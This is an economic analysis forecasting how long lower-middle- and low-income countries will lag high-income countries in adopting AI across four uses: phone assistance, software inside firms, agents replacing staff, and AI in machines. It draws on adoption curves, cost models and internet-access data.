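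Filippucci and colleagues forecast AI adoption in individual countries, counting only firms that use AI intensively in their core work. They estimate that about 7% of firms in Ireland and 0.2% in Mexico did so in 2024, and they assume that adoption will follow the S-curve of earlier technologies. In the United States, electricity reached 23% of firms within ten years of becoming easy to use, computers and the internet reached 40%, and mobile phones reached 60% of individuals. On these paths, 30% to 60% of firms in leading countries would use AI intensively in 2034, compared with 2% to 10% in Mexico and Colombia. Since Ireland was at 7% in 2024, Mexico and Colombia would be roughly ten years behind it.

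Every country in this forecast follows a curve of the same shape, so the result depends heavily on the starting figure. For India, that figure is very uncertain. A statistical model based on infrastructure, skills and innovation estimates that 0.04% of firms there use AI intensively. Several surveys suggest instead that Indian firms use AI about 50% more than American ones, which would make the figure 9.3%, more than 200 times as high. Because India is by far the most populous lower-middle-income country, this uncertainty affects any forecast for the whole group.

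Latham-Proença's central estimate of the lag is ten years, and he tests values from 5 to 20. He starts from the gap between fast and slow adopters, which was about six years for the internet and personal computers and eight for mobile phones. He then adds a few years because poorer countries use new technologies less. As a check, he shows that a tenfold cost disadvantage also produces a ten-year lag if machine costs halve every three years. At Epoch AI's rate of cost decline, the same disadvantage would disappear in 11 months, so the check applies better to machinery than to model output.

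His model also links the lag to how long automation takes in rich countries. If T is the time they need to go from 5% to 95% of the tasks that machines will eventually do, then:

D / T = ln(cost disadvantage) / (5.9 × ν)

Here ν measures how much tasks differ in difficulty. The rate at which machine costs fall does not affect the ratio, because a faster fall shortens both periods by the same proportion. Latham-Proença's central values are 10 years for D and 15 for T. If the ratio stays the same, poorer countries trail by 20 years when rich countries take 30, and by just over three when rich countries take five. Forecasters who expect very fast automation in rich countries should therefore be wary of also predicting a very long lag.

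If AI raised growth dramatically, even a short lag could greatly reduce a poorer country's income. In Latham-Proença's scenario of full automation, AI eventually adds 16 percentage points to yearly growth. A ten-year delay would then leave the country's income about 80% lower than it would have been without the delay, and a two-year delay would leave it about 27% lower. If machines took over only half of the remaining work, AI would add 5.7 points, and a ten-year delay would leave income about 43% lower. The growth rates are assumptions he took from a theoretical model of a fully automated economy.

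Two other well-known views are more about the overall speed of change than the gap between countries. GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic growth, which funds more investment. The model can project very rapid automation, but it represents the world as a single economy, so it can be used to estimate T but not D.

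In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations and institutions change slowly. They point to electricity, which raised factory productivity only after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines. Their argument is about how people put inventions to use, so rapid progress in AI models does not refute it. If they are right, T is long even in rich countries, and the ratio above implies that the lag in poorer ones could easily be 20 years.

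### Ranges for four uses of AI

These forecasts disagree partly because they cover different uses of AI. The table matches four uses to reference classes of earlier technologies. For each use, it gives a plausible range for how far poorer groups of countries will lag behind high-income countries in reaching the same level of use. The ranges combine arithmetic with judgement and are not statistical intervals.

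| Use of AI | Reference class | Level of use to reach | Lower-middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance on a phone | Mobile phones and mobile internet | A quarter of working-age people | 4–8 years | 7–25 years |
| Software inside firms | Company websites and business software | A quarter of formal firms use AI in their core work | 3–15 years | 10–25 years |
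| Agents that replace paid staff | Business software, plus a delay from low wages | A tenth of office work in formal firms | 5–20 years | 12–30 years |
| AI in machines | Numerically controlled machine tools and industrial robots | 10 driverless taxis per million people, or 10 AI-controlled robots per 10,000 factory workers | 8–30 years | 12–45 years |

**Assistance on a phone.** Microsoft estimates that AI use reached 25% of working-age people in the Global North around the end of 2025. In the Global South, it was 16.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and rising by about three percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 25% in about 2029, between three and four years after the Global North. Lower-middle-income countries will probably take longer, because the Global South also includes China and other richer countries. The upper end of the forecast, eight years, is the lag for mobile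 subscriptions in developing countries.

In low-income countries the main limit is internet access. Only 32% of people there are online, so if half of them used AI, that would be 16% of the population. For 25% of the population to use AI, half would have to be online. In Africa the share of people using mobile internet rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2015 and 2024. At that pace low-income countries would need almost 14 years to get half their people online, or about seven if access grew twice as fast. If only 40% of people online used AI, reaching 25% of the population would take about 23 years at the 1.3-point pace.

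Voice calls could make the lag shorter than this range. The World Bank recommends AI services that people can ring from a basic mobile phone, which would also help those who cannot read. In low-income countries 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, so if half of them used such a service, it would reach more than a quarter of that age group. Some tools also work offline. Chaar and colleagues mention Tumaini, an app for Colombian farmers that can diagnose most banana diseases without a connection.

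**Software inside firms.** The evidence conflicts most here. The World Bank reports that the share of firms using AI in the developing countries it surveyed has caught up with the US share, but that gaps are wider for more complex uses. The range therefore covers only AI in core work. Its lower end gives some weight to surveys showing high use in India, and its upper end reflects the lag of more than 15 years for company websites.

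Low-income countries are further behind. According to Chaar and colleagues, 32% of firms there had a website in 2024. In advanced economies, 55% of firms already had one by the late 2000s, so a lag of 20 years or more is quite possible. The lower end of the range, ten years, applies if firms can use AI through phones and messaging apps, with little new equipment.

These ranges also assume that poorer countries keep their access to good models. Providers can cut off access to models on their own servers, but not to open models that people have already downloaded. The World Bank lists many open models, including DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, but reports that the open share of notable new models has been falling steadily since 2020. If developers stopped releasing open models and governments restricted access to closed ones, firms in poorer countries could keep using older open models. Basic uses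 of AI might still spread as forecast, while these firms fell further behind those in richer countries in what they could do with it.

**Agents that replace paid staff.** A firm needs digital records and reliable connections before it can hand office work to agents, so the forecast starts from the lag for business software. Low wages then delay adoption by another one and a half to eight years, if equipment and engineering make up 20% to 30% of the initial cost and get 5% cheaper a year. The upper ends of the ranges are slightly below the sum of the two delays because the two would partly overlap.

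Workers in poor countries could lose jobs to AI long before local employers adopt it. Suppose an American bank pays US$12 an hour for a call-centre worker in Manila and would pay US$36 for one in the United States. The bank decides when to switch to an AI agent, so unreliable power or expensive loans in the Philippines do not delay the decision. If the agent's cost falls 13-fold a year, the agent becomes cheaper than the worker in Manila only five months after it becomes cheaper than the one in the United States. If the cost falls by 20% a year, the gap is about five years.

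A country that adopts AI agents late could still feel their effects early, through trade. The World Bank warns that countries with many call centres and back offices already face growing pressure. In South Asia, generative AI is changing jobs mainly in firms with foreign customers. So far, though, ChatGPT has displaced workers much less in low- and middle-income countries than in high-income ones, and employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. Some outsourcing firms may use AI to win more work. In Filippucci and colleagues' trade model, countries that adopt little AI still gain from cheaper imports, but lose competitiveness if they specialise in exports that AI affects strongly.

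**AI in machines.** For lower-middle-income countries, the calculation uses a unit labour cost that starts at a fifth of the rich-country level and rises by 2% a year, and machines that cost 1.5 times as much to run as in rich countries. The lag is about 8 years if machine costs fall by 20% a year and 28 years if they fall by 5%. The lags for earlier machines fall within this range. They were at least 16 years for numerically controlled machine tools in India and about 22 years for industrial robots in Mexico, which is a richer country. For low-income countries, the calculation uses a unit labour cost of a tenth of the rich-country level and machines that cost twice as much to run, which gives a lag of 12 to 42 years.

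Faster progress in robotics could shorten these lags considerably. By one estimate, the cost of making a humanoid robot fell 40% in a single year. If the cost of the whole job, including installation and repairs as well as the robot, fell that fast for a decade, the lag for lower-middle-income countries would be about four years.

Individual countries could also reach the level of use in the table earlier than forecast, because that level is low. The United States passed ten driverless taxis per million people in 2026. Nigeria has more than 230 million people, so it would need about 2,300 cars to match that. At the price of Baidu's car, they would cost about US$70 million. One well-financed operator in Lagos could bring the country to that level years early, even if nobody else in Nigeria could afford a driverless car.
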